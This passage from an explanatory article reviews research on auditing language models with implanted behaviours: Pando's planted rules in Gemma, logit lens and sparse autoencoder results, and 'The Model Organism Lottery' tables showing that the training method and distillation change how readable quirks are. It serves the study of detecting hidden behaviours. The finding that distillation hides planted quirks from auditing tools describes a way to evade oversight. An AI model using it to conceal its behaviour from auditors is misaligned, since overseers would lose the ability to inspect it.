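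Training damaged the models' use of language, which could well make them harder to read with a tool that translates activations into words. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of Pando's car models that had learned no explanations. The models scored 14% lower than the original Gemma on a test of conversation, and a judge could tell their worked solutions to maths problems from the original's about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

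To check this, Wang and colleagues trained the same 80 rules into fresh copies of Gemma by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one response over another instead of imitating a single target. The new models followed the rules at least 95% of the time, as before, but stayed closer to the original Gemma. The logit lens improved most on the rules where the new model had regained the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Together, four measures of closeness to the original model explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's change in performance, beyond the effect of tree depth. They explained only 1% for the agent that saw just the ten answers, so the new models' rules hadn't simply become easier to guess.

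This is a correlation, and it doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the ten answers alone on an undamaged model. The pattern also isn't universal. Wang and colleagues trained a separate set of models to give biased medical answers and read them with a method related to the logit lens. Models with a racial bias were easier to read if they had kept more medical knowledge, while models with a gender bias were harder to read if they had kept more conversational ability.

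Zhong and colleagues tried to keep their models closer to the original by mixing ordinary text or instructions into the training data, and the other tools still didn't help. But Wang and colleagues tested a few of those models and found that they scored 19% to 38% below the original on conversation, a larger drop than without mixing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the tools would perform on undamaged models.

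Random rules may also be harder to put into words than natural ones. A preference for Italian food has obvious words that a logit lens could return, but a rule that combines fuel economy, interior and horsepower doesn't. Pando's sparse autoencoders are also at a disadvantage because they were trained on the original Gemma, before the rules were planted. An auditor with enough computing power could train new ones on the finished model.

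Model size could also matter, at least for methods that rely on a model's description of itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained a single adapter on many models with implanted behaviours to make a model describe what it has learned. The adapter also worked on models trained in very different ways, and it worked better on larger models. A similar method might extract explanations from some models that appear to have none, but a model with 2 billion parameters is probably a poor choice for testing this.

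Pando is therefore demanding in some respects and easy in others, so its results don't strictly bound how well the tools would perform in real audits. They are good evidence that these tools, as packaged there, add little when an agent has to find an arbitrary rule from ten random inputs. Before assuming the same tools will fail on a natural model, a tester should at least repeat the experiment with undamaged models and rules that have a natural description.

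### One behaviour, seven training methods

Planted behaviours can also be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 models with planted behaviours to the models they were fine-tuned from. The differences in their activations reveal what the training was about, even on unrelated text. According to the paper, these traces are artificially strong, because ordinary training covers many subjects at once and should leave weaker ones. Pando's tools had access only to the fine-tuned models, so they couldn't make this comparison.

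Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much such results depend on how researchers plant a behaviour. (A "model organism" is a model trained to have a behaviour that researchers want to study.) They trained three harmless quirks into two language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The quirks were treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of military matters.

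The most realistic of their seven methods mixes training data for the quirk into a late stage of the model's general training, where it makes up less than 2.5% of the data. The other six train the quirk into a finished model, using preference pairs, transcripts that show the quirk, or synthetic documents that describe it. Each kind of data is used in two methods, one of which adds an equal amount of unrelated data.

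Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the length and speed of training so that all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one model only because that model's quirk was stronger. They then applied several tools to the difference in activations between each model and its predecessor, using prompts unrelated to the quirk.

The next table shows the last-layer logit lens results for the submarine quirk in OLMo. "Readability" is the average probability that the lens gives to words related to the quirk.

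| Training method | Shows the quirk | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Part of general training | 80.5% | 0.03 |
| Preference pairs, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 0.10 |
| Preference pairs only | 74.9% | 0.21 |
| Transcripts, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Transcripts only | 75.2% | 0.69 |

The model that showed the quirk most often was the hardest to read, with a readability score about a twentieth of the highest. The table leaves out the synthetic documents because they made the quirk too easy to spot in ordinary conversation. High scores depended on comparing each model with its predecessor. Without that comparison, the highest score fell from 0.69 to about 0.00001.

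No simple rule predicts which training method gives the most readable model, because the ranking of methods changed between quirks, and often between OLMo and Gemma. Mixing in unrelated data, which the paper on narrow fine-tuning recommends, lowered readability in the table above. Its effect was less consistent in eight comparisons using activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Accuracy fell substantially in two, rose in two and changed little in four. Training on the same data in a different order changed the results very little, but Szablewski and colleagues checked this only on the cake quirk, which was already hard to read.

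The largest overall drop came from distillation, in which one model learns from another's responses. Each trained model taught students of the other architecture (OLMo or Gemma). The students never saw the data that created the quirk, but they showed it about as often as their teachers. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% for their students.

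Accuracy depended heavily on how the teacher was trained. It was 28.9% for students whose teachers were trained on transcripts, 21.7% for synthetic documents and 5.6% for preference pairs. All the students learned by imitating their teachers' text, so the difference probably comes from that text. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data had an unnatural style that made the first models easy to interpret, and that students don't pick up this style because they see only the teacher's ordinary writing.

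Distillation doesn't always hide a quirk, though. When the teacher was an ordinary model instructed to show the quirk, its students were much easier to read. Some of those students also showed the quirk where they shouldn't have, or revealed it in conversation, which confounds the comparison. Even among the main models, two that show a quirk equally often on relevant prompts may behave differently elsewhere, so some of the differences in readability could reflect differences in behaviour that the tests missed.

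Still, the variation is too large to ignore. Different weights can carry out the same rule, as the example of two linear layers showed. A tester who plants a rule knows what the model's behaviour should follow, but the rule's form inside the model depends on the training method. If a benchmark's rules are all planted in the same way, as in Pando's original models, a tool's failure could be due to the tool or to that method. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend planting each behaviour in several ways, including by distillation from models trained on preference pairs, and checking that the versions show it equally often before comparing tools.
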